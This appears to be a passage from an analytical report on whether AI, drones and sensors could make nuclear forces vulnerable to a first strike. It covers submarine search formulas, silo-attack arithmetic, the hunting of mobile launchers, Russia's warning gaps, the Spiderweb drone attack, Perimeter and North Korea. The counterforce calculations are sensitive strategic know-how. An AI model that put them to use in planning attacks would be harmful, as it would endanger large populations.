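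Better software cannot recover information lost as sound travels through the sea. Listening for longer or with a larger array makes a faint sound easier to detect, but currents and temperature changes gradually distort the signal, which limits the benefit. A neural network also needs training examples, and a navy may have few recordings of an enemy's newest submarines.

AI could also combine reports from many sensors into a track, a running estimate of a submarine's position and heading. Each new report might belong to an existing track, a new submarine or a false alarm. Stefanick describes theoretical work from the 1980s which found that a tracking system can fail once false alarms become dense enough, even with unlimited computing power. Combining the raw sensor data before deciding what counts as a detection works better, but requires sending large amounts of data. Radio hardly penetrates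 seawater, and a drone may reveal itself if it transmits by sound or surfaces to use a satellite.

The third possibility is a large fleet of underwater drones that AI can steer and coordinate without crews. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the largest in Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*:

| Drone | Length | Speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
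| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 12 m | 13 km/h | 1,600 km |
| Orca (United States) | 26 m | 15 km/h | 12,000 km |
| China's largest type, in testing | 40 m | 37 km/h (claimed) | 18,500 km |

### Searching an open ocean with drones

Stefanick says that American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Suppose that they use 20 million. A drone moving at speed v that can detect a submarine within a distance r sweeps an area of 2rv every hour. Submarines move, so one may slip into water that a drone has already searched. The standard formula for such a search is:

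Chance of finding a given submarine = 1 − e^(−2rvNt/A)

N is the number of drones, t is the search time, A is the area and e is about 2.718. Reaching a 95 per cent chance takes about three times as long as sweeping the whole area once, and 99 per cent takes more than four times as long.

The table assumes drones that travel at the Orca's speed of 15 km/h. The detection distances are illustrative, because navies keep the real ones secret. The last column is the minimum number of fixed sensors needed to watch the whole area continuously.

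| Detection distance | Drones for a 95% chance of finding a given submarine in 30 days | Sensors to watch the whole area all the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 2,800 | 6.4 million |
| 5 km | 560 | 255,000 |
| 20 km | 140 | 16,000 |

The middle column understates the difficulty and expense of the search, which may look affordable for a rich country. An Orca would use 10,800 km of its 12,000 km range during the search, so it could barely reach the area and could not return. Keeping 560 drones on station would take a fleet several times as large. The column also gives the chance of meeting each submarine once at some point in the month, but at any one moment 560 drones would cover about 0.2 per cent of the ocean.

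An attacker planning a first strike would need to know every submarine's position at the same moment. If a drone lost contact with a submarine moving at 10 km/h, a day later the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 180,000 square kilometres. Drones would therefore have to keep following each submarine they found. A nuclear-powered submarine that noticed an Orca drone behind it could outrun the drone, but would make more noise.

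AI can reduce these numbers by making each sensor better. If new software could recognise a signal half as strong, a detection distance of 5 km would grow to about 7 km in open water. The month-long search would need about 390 drones instead of 560, and the permanent watch about 127,000 sensors instead of 255,000. To cut the permanent watch to 2,500 sensors, the software would have to recognise a signal 100 times weaker. The gain would be larger in waters where sound spreads out more slowly with distance. Sanchez expects only a modest improvement, far less than a hundredfold.

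False alarms would slow the search, because a drone would have to break off to investigate each one. If each of the 560 drones made 1,000 decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in a million decisions, together they would raise about 400 false alarms in a month. They would make roughly 20 real contacts in that time, assuming seven American boats were at sea and the drones met each about three times on average. AI that cut the error rate to a tenth would reduce the false alarms to about 40, but a defender could raise the number again with cheap decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

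### The argument that the oceans are becoming transparent

People who expect that submarines will no longer be able to hide point first to the number and price of sensors. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a Chinese plan for a sensor network from the seabed to space. The Chinese navy practised parts of the plan with Russia near Vladivostok in August 2025. The plan has five layers: seabed microphones joined by cables, communication buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and an AI system called the "Deep Blue Brain" that would combine the data.

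The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that drones will improve faster than submarines can respond. Drones are cheap, and they are so quiet and slow that passive sonar struggles to hear them. A submarine that used active sonar to look for them would expose itself. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* warns that quantum sensors, which detect tiny changes in gravity, magnetism and light, could defeat weapons that rely on stealth. Horowitz cites a Chinese team that tested a quantum magnetic sensor on a drone to find submarines more quickly and accurately.

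Most of this evidence concerns plans and prototypes. Horowitz takes the Chinese programme seriously, but found that universities and research institutes were still developing the sensors and software. He thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating under water is so hard. He noted that using the quantum sensor would require a huge network in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Even there, the rapid weakening of magnetic signals with distance would limit a more sensitive instrument.

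Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands the US Navy's submarines, gave a more limited forecast in *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific* (Seif, 2026). He told a congressional commission to expect "a narrowing of the stealth margin" near chokepoints and important operating areas rather than a transparent ocean. His doubt about transparency carries some weight because he was asking for more submarines and drones, which gave him a reason to stress the danger.

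Seif is mainly concerned with attack submarines, which would have to fight close to China. Clark and Walton, analysts at the Hudson Institute, likewise warn that Chinese sensors, aircraft and mines in the South and East China Seas could keep American submarines from sinking an invasion fleet. American missile submarines do not need to go there. A network that could reliably detect submarines in the Taiwan Strait would therefore do the United States considerable harm in a war over Taiwan but hardly affect its second-strike capability.

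Stefanick responds to the transparency argument that the same technology also helps the side being hunted. Seabed sensors are much easier to install and repair near home than across an ocean, and a defender can use them to find the hunters. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. However, his argument applies better to steady progress on both sides than to a sudden breakthrough by one, which could create the kind of temporary vulnerability that worries Winter-Levy.

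Chinese writers also disagree about whether drones could track missile submarines. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, some expect cheap drones to wait at the chokepoints that missile submarines must pass, detect each boat and follow it continuously. Others reply that no country could deploy enough drones to cover so much sea. A scholar at the University of International Relations in Beijing said Chinese researchers study the problem because China has fewer missile submarines than other nuclear powers and its submarines perform worse.

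Each side in the Chinese debate is right about a different fleet. The open-ocean example supports the sceptics on American submarines, because even under generous assumptions almost all of their patrol area is unwatched at any moment. But China's submarines have to pass a known point on a known route, so a hunter does not have to search for them.

### Why Chinese boats are easier to hunt

Cote (2019) wrote that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. American missile submarines sail from Washington State and Georgia straight into the Pacific and the Atlantic. They operate alone and don't need warships to protect them. China has no seabed listening network near those coasts and no allies there to host one.

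Chinese submarines leave from Hainan, within reach of U.S. and partner sensors and aircraft. Brookes reported that Chinese military academics see a high risk of detection as the boats leave port. To reach the open Pacific, a submarine must then pass through a chokepoint such as the Miyako Strait. If it stays in home waters, it has less sea to hide in and, with JL-3 missiles, can reach only a corner of the continental United States, and only from the northern part of those waters.

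American attack submarines also outnumber the Chinese missile submarines they hunt. In 2022 the United States had 50 attack submarines, about half of them in the Pacific, and China had six missile submarines. The analyst David Logan, quoted by Asia Times, found a Chinese assessment that this force was enough to track every Type 094 on patrol in peacetime. Western officials have said privately that the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain already try to track the Chinese submarines as if they were fully armed.

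The chance that a force loses every boat at sea is (d × k)^N, where d is the chance that an attacker finds each boat, k is the chance that it destroys a boat it has found, and N is the number of boats at sea. Suppose that d is 50 per cent and k is 90 per cent. China, with one boat on patrol, would have a 45 per cent chance of losing its whole force at sea. The United States, with seven, would have a chance of about 0.4 per cent. That second figure overstates the risk, since nobody has shown a way to find even one in ten of the American boats.

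China's answer is the bastion, an area of sea that ships, aircraft, mines and air defences protect. When its missile submarines are in the South China Sea, warships and aircraft usually escort them. AI and cheap sensors could make this defence considerably stronger. Stefanick compares an attack submarine's hunt in a bastion to two random searches running at once, one by the hunter for the missile boat and one by the defender's sensors for the hunter. The chance that the defender succeeds first is:

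Defender's rate of detection / (defender's rate + hunter's rate)

If the hunter takes 30 days on average to find the missile boat, and the sensors take 30 days on average to find the hunter, each is equally likely to succeed first. If China installs three times as many sensors, the sensors will succeed first in three cases out of four. Even a hunter that succeeds first is not safe, because the missile boat can expose any pursuer by passing over its own side's sensors. CIA analysts called this "delousing" during the Cold War.

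Ships and attack submarines that guard missile submarines in a bastion can't fight elsewhere, which would hurt China most in a war over Taiwan. American submarines hunting Chinese warships in the same waters might also sink a missile submarine by accident, or China might think they were trying to sink one and fear for its nuclear forces during a conventional war.

### What could reverse the asymmetry

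China could close much of the gap without finding American submarines. If the Type 096 is as quiet as Russia's newest boats, American sonar would have to be closer to hear it. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Russia was helping China with quieter propulsion. If the JL-4 missile has enough range, Chinese submarines would not need to pass a chokepoint or use the Bohai Sea. Brookes expects a quieter submarine and a longer-range missile together to let China threaten the American mainland from bastions. China could also more easily keep two or three submarines at sea if it had eight to ten, which Kristensen and colleagues think possible.

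Eliminating the American advantage would take much more. China would need sensors across the Pacific and the Atlantic, or a way to start tracking each submarine as it leaves port. Tracking from port is cheaper, and China's largest drone appears to have the range for it. The crossing to the coast of Washington State is roughly 9,000 km, which would leave about half of the drone's claimed 18,500 km range for waiting and following. But a drone that had to return home would have almost no range left for this, and the US Navy escorts its missile submarines to the point where they dive, so it might find a drone waiting there. China would also have to keep several drones off each US coast and replace them continually, because missing a few submarines would leave hundreds of warheads at sea.

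The United States could also weaken its own position. Submarines need skilled maintenance to stay quiet, and Stefanick expects such maintenance to matter more over the next 20 years than big changes in design. Delays to the Columbia class or long repairs to the ageing Ohio boats would leave fewer submarines at sea, and those in port are as easy to find as silos. With three boats on patrol instead of seven, the attacker in the earlier example would have about a 9% chance of destroying them all.

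## American and Russian land-based missiles and bombers

American and Russian missile silos are as easy to find as China's. They are less vulnerable because destroying them would take a very large number of warheads, and because both countries can fire their missiles within minutes. Russia also has more truck-borne missiles than China and carries more warheads on them. Bombers are the weak part of both forces. In June 2025 Ukraine destroyed several Russian bombers with small drones launched from trucks.

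### The price of the American silos

The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles, each with a single warhead, spread across five states, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. The Heritage Foundation (2026) counts 450 silos, so 50 are empty. An attacker that could not tell which were empty would have to aim at all 450.

The table uses the silo formula from the discussion of China, again with a lethal radius of 200 metres. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 1,596 warheads deployed on missiles, 892 on land and 704 on submarines.

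| Attack | Warheads used | Share of Russia's deployed missile warheads | Minutemen left if CEP is 100 m | Minutemen left if CEP is 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead per silo | 450 | 28% | 25 | 200 |
| Two warheads per silo | 900 | 56% | 2 | 100 |

In the second row, Russia would use 900 warheads to destroy at most 400. It would then have about 700 left on its missiles, while American submarines at sea would still carry roughly 450.

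China could not mount this attack today. Its intercontinental missiles carry just over 400 warheads, fewer than one for each American silo. If it fills its new silos and has about 600 warheads, it could aim one at each American silo and have about 150 left for all other targets in the United States.

With New START over, Russia could carry out the attack using a smaller share of its deployed warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent by loading stored ones. That would bring the total to about 2,870, and the 900 used in the attack would be less than a third of it. Russia could arm its bombers within days, but loading its submarines could take months and its land-based missiles several years.

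The United States might respond by putting more warheads on Minuteman, which the Air Force told TWZ it is ready to do. This would make each silo a more attractive target. If every missile carried three warheads, as Minuteman once did, an attacker would use 900 warheads to destroy 1,200.

Better AI would change these numbers very little. The attacker already knows where the silos are. If its software could identify the 50 empty ones from years of satellite images, the attacker would need 800 warheads instead of 900. Greater accuracy would help much more, as the last two columns show, but it depends mainly on the missile's guidance instruments. An attacker would have to build and test better instruments, and the tests would be hard to hide.

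### Launch under attack

The missiles' other protection is that they can launch quickly. The Heritage Foundation calls the Minuteman force the most promptly responsive part of the American arsenal because it is constantly ready and in direct communication with commanders. If the president gave the order in time, the attacker's 900 warheads would hit empty silos. American planners call this option launch under attack.

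Russia could shorten the half-hour warning by firing from submarines near the American coast, but it has only 704 warheads deployed on submarines, too few to aim two at each silo. Most of those submarines would also have to leave their home waters together, which the US Navy would probably notice. Russia would have to include slower land-based missiles in the attack, which would give the United States more time to respond.

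A false alarm is as dangerous for the United States and Russia as it is for China. The United States has less need to risk launching on one, because its submarines could retaliate even if every silo were destroyed, but an attacker still can't count on the president waiting for the missiles to land.

### An old missile and a late replacement

The Minuteman III has been on alert for 55 years. The Air Force plans to replace it with a new silo missile, Sentinel, which was supposed to enter service in 2029 and cost about $77.7 billion. By January 2024 the expected cost had reached about $160 billion, mostly because of the silos and launch control centres, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). The Pentagon kept the programme but ordered a restructuring, which it expected to cut the cost to about $141 billion.

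The Air Force now expects the first Sentinels to be ready in the early 2030s. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, warned that Sentinel's software was behind schedule and that Minuteman might have to serve until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) reports that the auditors also worried about running out of parts for the annual test flights. The auditors expected Sentinel's first flight in March 2028. By September the Air Force was preparing to launch one from a test pad in June 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*.

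These delays affect whether the missiles would work more than whether they would survive. An old missile is no easier to hit than a new one, because an attacker has to aim at its silo either way. But fewer test flights would leave American planners less sure how many missiles would launch. If one in five failed, 320 would still leave their silos.

### Bombers at three bases

American nuclear bombers are based at Minot in North Dakota, Barksdale in Louisiana and Whiteman in Missouri. TWZ reports that 46 of the 76 B-52s can carry nuclear weapons, and the smaller B-2 fleet can too. About 300 warheads are assigned to the bomber bases, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, a summary of the Bulletin's estimates by the Argentine defence university UNDEF.

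Six warheads, two for each of the three bomber bases, could destroy every American bomber on the ground. An attacker would destroy more per warhead there than at any other American target. The bombers have not been on round-the-clock alert since 1991, so a surprise attack would catch most of them parked. In a crisis, the Air Force could load weapons, move aircraft to other airfields and keep some in the air.

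AI could help an attacker notice these preparations by counting the aircraft in every new satellite image. This would matter less than it would for China's mobile launchers, because an attacker that missed the moment would still face the submarines and silos. Davis, who leads the Air Force command for bombers and land-based missiles, told senators in 2026 that there was "no remaining margin" in these ageing forces. Davis was arguing for new weapons, but the forces are certainly old, and the B-52H has flown for 64 years.

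### Russia's forces

Russia spreads its long-range warheads across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The table combines Kristensen and colleagues' totals with the figures for each missile in *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), and includes stored warheads.

| Force | Number | Warheads assigned |
|---|---|---|
| SS-18 missiles in silos | 40 | up to 400 |
| Other silo missiles | 86 | 134 |
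| Yars missiles on trucks | 180 | up to 540 |
| Topol-M missiles on trucks | 18 | 18 |
| Submarine missiles | 208 on 13 boats | up to 928 |
| Heavy bombers | about 60 | 586 |

The silos are the most exposed part of Russia's missile force. An American attacker would need about 250 warheads to put two on each of the 126 silos, and could destroy up to 534 Russian warheads. Attacking the 40 SS-18s would be even more efficient, using 80 warheads to destroy up to 400.

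Whether the SS-18s still work is disputed. They date from 1988 to 1992, and Russia can no longer get help from the Ukrainian engineers who built them. *Current status*, a page on analyst Pavel Podvig's Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces website, lists 310 operational land-based missiles, none of them SS-18s. The SS-18's replacement, Sarmat, was due in 2018. A failed test in September 2024 badly damaged its launch site, and a test in May 2026 was its first known success in four years. Like the SS-18, each Sarmat is likely to carry up to ten warheads, so it will be just as attractive a target.

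The submarines are much safer. Eight of the 13 belong to the Northern Fleet and five to the Pacific Fleet. Their missiles can reach the United States from the Barents Sea, off Russia's northern coast, so the submarines do not have to cross an ocean. One fired a test missile from there in October 2025. Russian ships, aircraft and attack submarines can defend those waters, as China tries to do in the South China Sea. Russia's newer boats are also quieter than China's.

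Kristensen and colleagues think two of Russia's missile submarines are usually under repair and the other 11 carry about 64 warheads each. The submarines in the Pacific are somewhat easier to watch. In September 2025 Japan's navy spotted one of the newest in the La Pérouse Strait, the first such sighting. But an attacker that destroyed every silo, truck and bomber and missed one loaded submarine could still face about 64 warheads.

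### Could the United States find the trucks?

Russia has 198 mobile launchers with up to 558 warheads, while China has 136 with up to 192. The table applies the earlier calculation for China to Russia's forces. In the table, every launcher has left its garrison, and the chance of detection is 60 per cent on the road and 60 per cent at the hiding place unless the row gives another figure.

| | Launchers that survive | Warheads on them |
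|---|---|---|
| China | 33 | about 47 |
| Russia | 48 | about 136 |
| China, both chances of detection at 90% | 15 | about 21 |
| Russia, both chances of detection at 90% | 22 | about 61 |

Readiness widens the gap between Russia and China, because Russia's missiles already carry their warheads, while China probably keeps most of its warheads in storage. Nobody outside the two governments knows how many Russian trucks are away from their garrisons on an ordinary day. If one in five were away, about 11 launchers with roughly 30 warheads would survive a surprise attack at the 60 per cent detection rates. China, with all its trucks in their garrisons, would keep about one launcher. Russian crews may also be able to fire from inside the garrison, because Soviet engineers built the garages with sliding roofs.

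Russia's geography both helps and hinders the survival of its mobile missiles. The units are spread from near Moscow to eastern Siberia, and much of the country is forest, which hides trucks from radar satellites. But Russia has fewer roads than China, and the heavy SS-25 could use only some of them, so an attacker might need fewer warheads to cover the usable roads. Satellites in near-polar orbits also pass over Russia more often than over China, because their paths converge towards the poles. They make about 40 per cent more passes at 55 degrees north than at 35 degrees.

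The number of warheads needed may be a bigger obstacle than the sensors. At Li's lower figure of eight warheads for each moving truck, an attack on all 198 would take 1,584, and the United States has about 1,370 deployed on missiles. Even if sparse roads cut the figure to four per truck, the attack would take 792, not counting the warheads needed for silos, airfields and submarine bases.

At least five of Russia's mobile missile divisions have Peresvet lasers, which Russia says cover the launchers' movements. Kristensen and colleagues think one purpose may be to blind spy satellites. The commander of Russia's missile force has also described plans for a new truck-borne missile that would be harder to detect and more mobile than Yars.

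Other changes help the attacker. Some garrisons have not expanded to fit the new launchers' support vehicles, so crews park these vehicles outside under camouflage nets. Software that checked images for missing support vehicles might reveal that a unit had left, even if its launchers were normally kept indoors.

American sensing could probably find many Russian launchers, particularly those in garrisons, and AI would increase the share found, but finding nearly all of them is very unlikely. Under the assumptions that gave an attacker a one-in-15 chance of destroying all of China's launchers, the chance of destroying all 198 of Russia's would be about one in 50.

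### Gaps in Russia's warning

Russia's nuclear policy, updated in 2024, allows it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Its Tundra satellites should provide the first data. NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) says that Russia had six of them and needs at least four for a minimal system. In December 2025 Podvig reported in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one appeared to be working, but wrote a few days later that the satellites "may not be dead yet", so the number still working is uncertain.

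Without warning satellites, Russia would rely on ground radars, which cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. A radar that detects a warhead 6,000 km away gives about 14 minutes' notice. In that time, Putin would have to decide, and either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff would have to approve the order. Russia managed this way for some time after 2014, when it had no warning satellites. It can tolerate the lack of satellites because it also has missiles on trucks and submarines, but its silo-based missiles would be less likely to launch in time, and its leaders would be more likely to act on one kind of sensor alone.

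### The attack of 1 June 2025

Ukraine's Security Service, the SBU, spent 18 months preparing Operation Spiderweb, an attack on Russia's long-range aircraft, according to CSIS. It hid small explosive drones in cargo trucks, moved the trucks close to five air bases and launched the drones from them on 1 June 2025.

Since 2022, Russia had moved most of its bombers away from Engels, a base within reach of drones flying from Ukraine. But one of the bases Ukraine hit was Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from the Ukrainian border, which the drones could reach because they were launched from a truck nearby.

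AI played a supporting role. The SBU said that pilots controlled the drones remotely and that some drones used AI to follow a planned route to the target after losing their signal. Since the SBU claimed this for only some of the drones, human pilots probably did most of the flying. The AI would still have been valuable, because jamming the radio link is one of the cheapest defences against small drones and does not stop one that can finish the flight without it. The targets were also far easier to recognise than missile trucks, because bombers are large, have a distinctive shape and stand on airfields whose layout the attacker already knows.

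Estimates of the damage vary greatly:

- CSIS counts 40 aircraft successfully targeted and cites experts who thought Ukraine might have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's working strategic bombers.
- Kristensen and colleagues could confirm seven destroyed Tu-95 heavy bombers in satellite images, four at Olenegorsk and three at Belaya, and cite a report that an eighth was damaged.
- Other analysts have put the number of destroyed Tu-95s at about ten.

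The estimates differ largely because they count different things. CSIS counts the Tu-22M3, a shorter-range bomber, as strategic, and it includes damaged aircraft as well as destroyed ones. If all 40 aircraft were bombers and made up 70 per cent of those in working order, Russia had only about 57 working bombers before the attack. The satellite count covers only visibly wrecked heavy bombers, and the seven it found were roughly a tenth of the 67 or so that Russia had before the attack. The higher figure may be a fair measure of the harm to Russia's conventional air campaign, but the lower one is a better measure of the harm to its nuclear force.

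If Russia had lost every heavy bomber, it would still have had about 1,600 warheads on missiles. Bombers account for about 200 of its 1,796 deployed long-range warheads, and Kristensen and colleagues think those warheads are stored at Engels and Ukrainka, not at the two bases where the Tu-95s burned. A drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive can destroy a fueled aircraft, but it cannot break open a silo or reach a submerged submarine.

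Mobile launchers are more vulnerable than silos to smuggled drones, which Israel used against Iranian launchers in June 2025. An attacker that placed drones near Russian or Chinese garrisons could hit the launchers there without triggering missile warning systems, but it would have to prepare many sites at once and keep them all secret.

Parked bombers are exposed in the same way in any country. CSIS describes a "severe lack" of defences for American bombers and argues that protecting them would be stabilising, because shelters and air defences would not threaten China's ability to retaliate. It makes the same argument for short-range interceptors that could defend only missile silos.

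After the Spiderweb attack, Russia moved most of its Tu-95s to Ukrainka in the far east and scattered its newer Tu-160s. Gathering the Tu-95s at one base makes them easier to guard against drones but also easier to destroy with a nuclear missile. Russia's 2024 policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if an attack disrupts its nuclear response. Spiderweb arguably met that condition, but Russia did not use them.

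### Burevestnik and Poseidon

Russia has also invested in weapons meant to get past American missile defences. The Burevestnik, which it announced in 2018, is a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, so it could fly for days. Hecla and Kemp (2026), in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, used Russian videos to estimate that it is about 9.5 metres long and flies below the speed of sound. Its reactor probably heats the air directly, which would leave a radioactive trail.

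The test record is poor but improving. Hecla and Kemp cite more than a dozen failed launches before 2020. An explosion during the recovery of one missile in 2019 killed at least five scientists. In October 2025 Russia said the missile had flown 14,000 km in 15 hours. Norwegian officials confirmed a test and said the missile had flown much longer than before, but did not confirm the distance.

Russian commentators describe Burevestnik as a revenge weapon, which suggests they expect Russia to use it after an attack. Some also say it can change its own route to avoid defences. At about 930 km/h, the speed of the claimed test, it would need around eight hours to reach the American east coast. It would also have to survive until launch. Its suspected base near Cherepovets, north of Moscow, has nine fixed pads beside a warhead store, and satellites have already photographed the pads. Unless Russia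 hides some missiles elsewhere or launches them on warning of an attack, about 18 attacking warheads could destroy the whole force.

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range and a rumoured warhead of several megatons. It would travel under water, where missile interceptors cannot reach it. Russia tested it in October 2025, but Kristensen and colleagues did not think it was operational in March 2026. One submarine built to carry up to six has been in service since 2022, and Russia launched a second in November 2025. Poseidon adds little to survivability until it leaves its submarine, so its value as a second-strike weapon depends on one of two or three submarines staying hidden.

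Both weapons would help Russia retaliate even if a defence could stop most of its ballistic missiles. They would help less against an attacker with better sensors, because Russia plans to keep them in a few places. Its ordinary submarine-launched missiles already offer more protection against a first strike.

### Perimeter

An attacker could also try to stop retaliation by killing Russia's leaders or cutting their links to the missiles. Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers call the Dead Hand, is meant to get the launch order through anyway. It launches a rocket that transmits orders and codes to missile units as it flies. Russia recently replaced these rockets at Yurya, east of Moscow, with a newer type, the Sirena-M. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* lists three Sirena-Ms.

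In September 2026, after searching about 2.5 million Russian documents, the Sunday Times, the Danish organisation Danwatch and the Russian Dossier Center described a bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals that they linked to Perimeter. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises their findings that the bunker has about 20,000 tonnes of steel, at least 24 underground chambers, and exits some 2.5 km apart. Intensive work began in 2018, and a Russian colonel wrote that the site went on combat duty in 2023.

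The journalists concluded that Russia had revived Perimeter, the system known as the Dead Hand. Podvig told The Insider that the bunker was real but that "nothing was ever deactivated". He describes Perimeter as a backup communications channel whose rockets fly only after a person at a central or reserve command post gives the order. Soviet designers considered a version that would launch automatically unless someone stopped it in time, but dropped it because they feared that nobody would be able to.

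A retired Russian general, V. G. Khalin, wrote in 2026 that the site had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". This conflicts with Podvig's account, and no public document settles the matter. Khalin may have meant that the system can pass on an order automatically once a person has given it. A 1985 Communist Party document that Podvig analysed in 2006 supports his account, but it cannot show what engineers installed after 2018.

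The timing suggests that Russia is worried about American weapons. *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (Yesina, 2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper, quotes Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, who thinks Russia fears growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence studies in Norway, pointed to the bunker-busting bombs the United States had used in Iran. A deeper command post protects the people who would give the order, but the order still depends on the rockets. If Russia has only three, an attacker would have far fewer targets to find than if it had to hunt for 198 missile trucks.

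## Smaller arsenals: Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel

The United States or Russia could lose all its bombers and silos and still retaliate with hundreds of warheads. The six smallest nuclear states have between 60 and 290 warheads each, and some rely on a single type of weapon, which could make them more vulnerable to better sensors and AI. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press predicted that the most powerful countries would keep their forces secure, while weaker countries with smaller arsenals would struggle to do so. The prediction fits North Korea well but fits Britain, France and Israel poorly, because few of those three countries' enemies could find their weapons.

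### North Korea's missile trucks

North Korea has about 60 nuclear weapons, most of them for truck-mounted missiles, according to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026). It has at least ten intercontinental missiles, probably a similar number of intermediate-range ones, and more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

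North Korea is a difficult place to hide missiles. It is about a fourteenth the size of Iran, and its obsolescent air force could not keep American and South Korean aircraft away for long. It cannot yet hide them at sea either. Its first submarine meant to carry several ballistic missiles, a converted diesel boat, has not begun sea trials, and in 38 North's assessment all its submarines are far too noisy to escape a wartime hunt. A nuclear-powered submarine that North Korea revealed in March 2025 is probably years from service.

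38 North still expects the trucks to be highly survivable once they reach hiding places in the field. Launchers survived determined air campaigns in Iraq, in Yemen and, to a lesser extent, in Iran. But this depends on North Korea sending the trucks out before the attack, as China would also have to do.

Suppose an attack destroyed nine in ten launchers of every kind, and each of the 60 weapons was on its own launcher. About six weapons would survive, and the chance that none did would be less than 0.2 per cent. On average, one of the ten intercontinental missiles would survive, but there would be a 35 per cent chance that none did. The same attack could therefore leave American cities fairly safe but Seoul and Tokyo in serious danger.

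### How much of the road network could sensors watch?

Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that advances in technology are making it harder for states to hide their arsenals. Using North Korea as the test case, they built a digital map of its roads, worked out which stretches the mountains would hide from a sensor in a given position, and calculated how much of the network different sensors could see.

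| Sensor | Share of roads in view | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | 90% on an average usable pass | At best, 24 minutes between passes |
| Four Global Hawk drones, 80 km outside the border | 54%, continuously | Range and mountains |
| Four stealth drones inside the country | 84%, within five minutes of a tip-off | Air defences, and a sensor range of 50 km |
| Both groups of drones | 97% | The stealth drones still need a tip-off |

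The satellites can detect moving vehicles in a strip 150 km wide, enough to cover every road within two hours' drive of a missile base. Each satellite makes about 2.5 useful passes a day. The 24-minute gap assumes that the United States and its allies pool the images from their military radar satellites, which they might not have arranged before a war.

The 97 per cent is the share of roads the drones could watch, not the chance of finding a launcher. Only 54 per cent of the roads would be under constant watch. On another 43 per cent, something else would have to notice a vehicle first and direct a stealth drone to it. A satellite could do this only if the launcher happened to be moving as the satellite passed.

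If the passes are brief and come every 24 minutes, a launcher that drives for 15 minutes between two shelters has about a 56 per cent chance of being on a visible stretch of road during a pass. If it drives for only five minutes, the chance falls to about 19 per cent, and it may be under cover before the drone arrives. A crew that knew the satellites' timetable could lower the chance further. Lieber and Press accepted that launchers might dash from shelter to shelter, but thought that such short gaps between passes would leave little room for mistakes.

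AI would help most in turning a satellite's detection of a launcher into instructions for a drone before the launcher disappears. Inside Science reported that the volume of satellite data was one obstacle to hunting launchers, but targeting software such as Maven has since greatly reduced that obstacle.

### Objections and changes since 2017

Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, thought Lieber and Press's article could give readers an exaggerated impression of how exposed mobile missiles are. Lieber and Press had admitted in a footnote that their results do not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Ludvik also pointed out that the survivability of small arsenals has always been doubtful, and that stronger enemies have considered destroying them but have never done so. Conventional deterrence, allies, norms and geography all held these enemies back. For example,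 North Korea has artillery within range of Seoul, a threat that satellites do not remove.

Lieber told Inside Science that North Korea would develop countermeasures to whatever the United States built. But he and Press argued in their article that many countermeasures create a new weakness. If launchers avoid the coast to escape offshore drones, they crowd into the north-central part of the country, which leaves a smaller area to search. If crews stop using their radios, they may not receive the order to fire. Air defences around a hidden base may reveal that the base is important.

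North Korea has improved its force considerably since then. It first tested a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-18, in April 2023 (Heritage Foundation, 2026). Crews do not have to fuel such a missile before launch, so they need fewer support vehicles and spend less time in the open. 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026) found that the country was expanding its capacity to make missiles, launchers and the material for warheads. DW's *North Korea quietly ramps up its nuclear program* (2026) reported that Kim Jong Un visited a new factory for nuclear material in June.

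Launchers without nuclear warheads can also serve as decoys. The Institute for the Study of War judged in its *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026* (2026) that North Korea wanted a variety of launchers to help its nuclear force survive, but that most of the new systems were unlikely to carry nuclear warheads. An attacker might have to hunt for them all, as with China's DF-26s.

South Korea and the United States have also become better at hunting for North Korea's launchers. South Korea has launched five military reconnaissance satellites since December 2023, four of them with radar. At 2.5 useful passes each, those four would cut the 24-minute gap to about 21 minutes if nothing else had changed. The larger change is probably in software, which the United States has now used in a long campaign against real launchers in Iran, although about half of them were still intact after five weeks.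 On balance, North Korea's shorter-range missiles are probably harder to eliminate now than in 2017 because there are so many places to look. Its few intercontinental missiles remain vulnerable, especially before they leave their bases.

### Retaliation if the leadership dies

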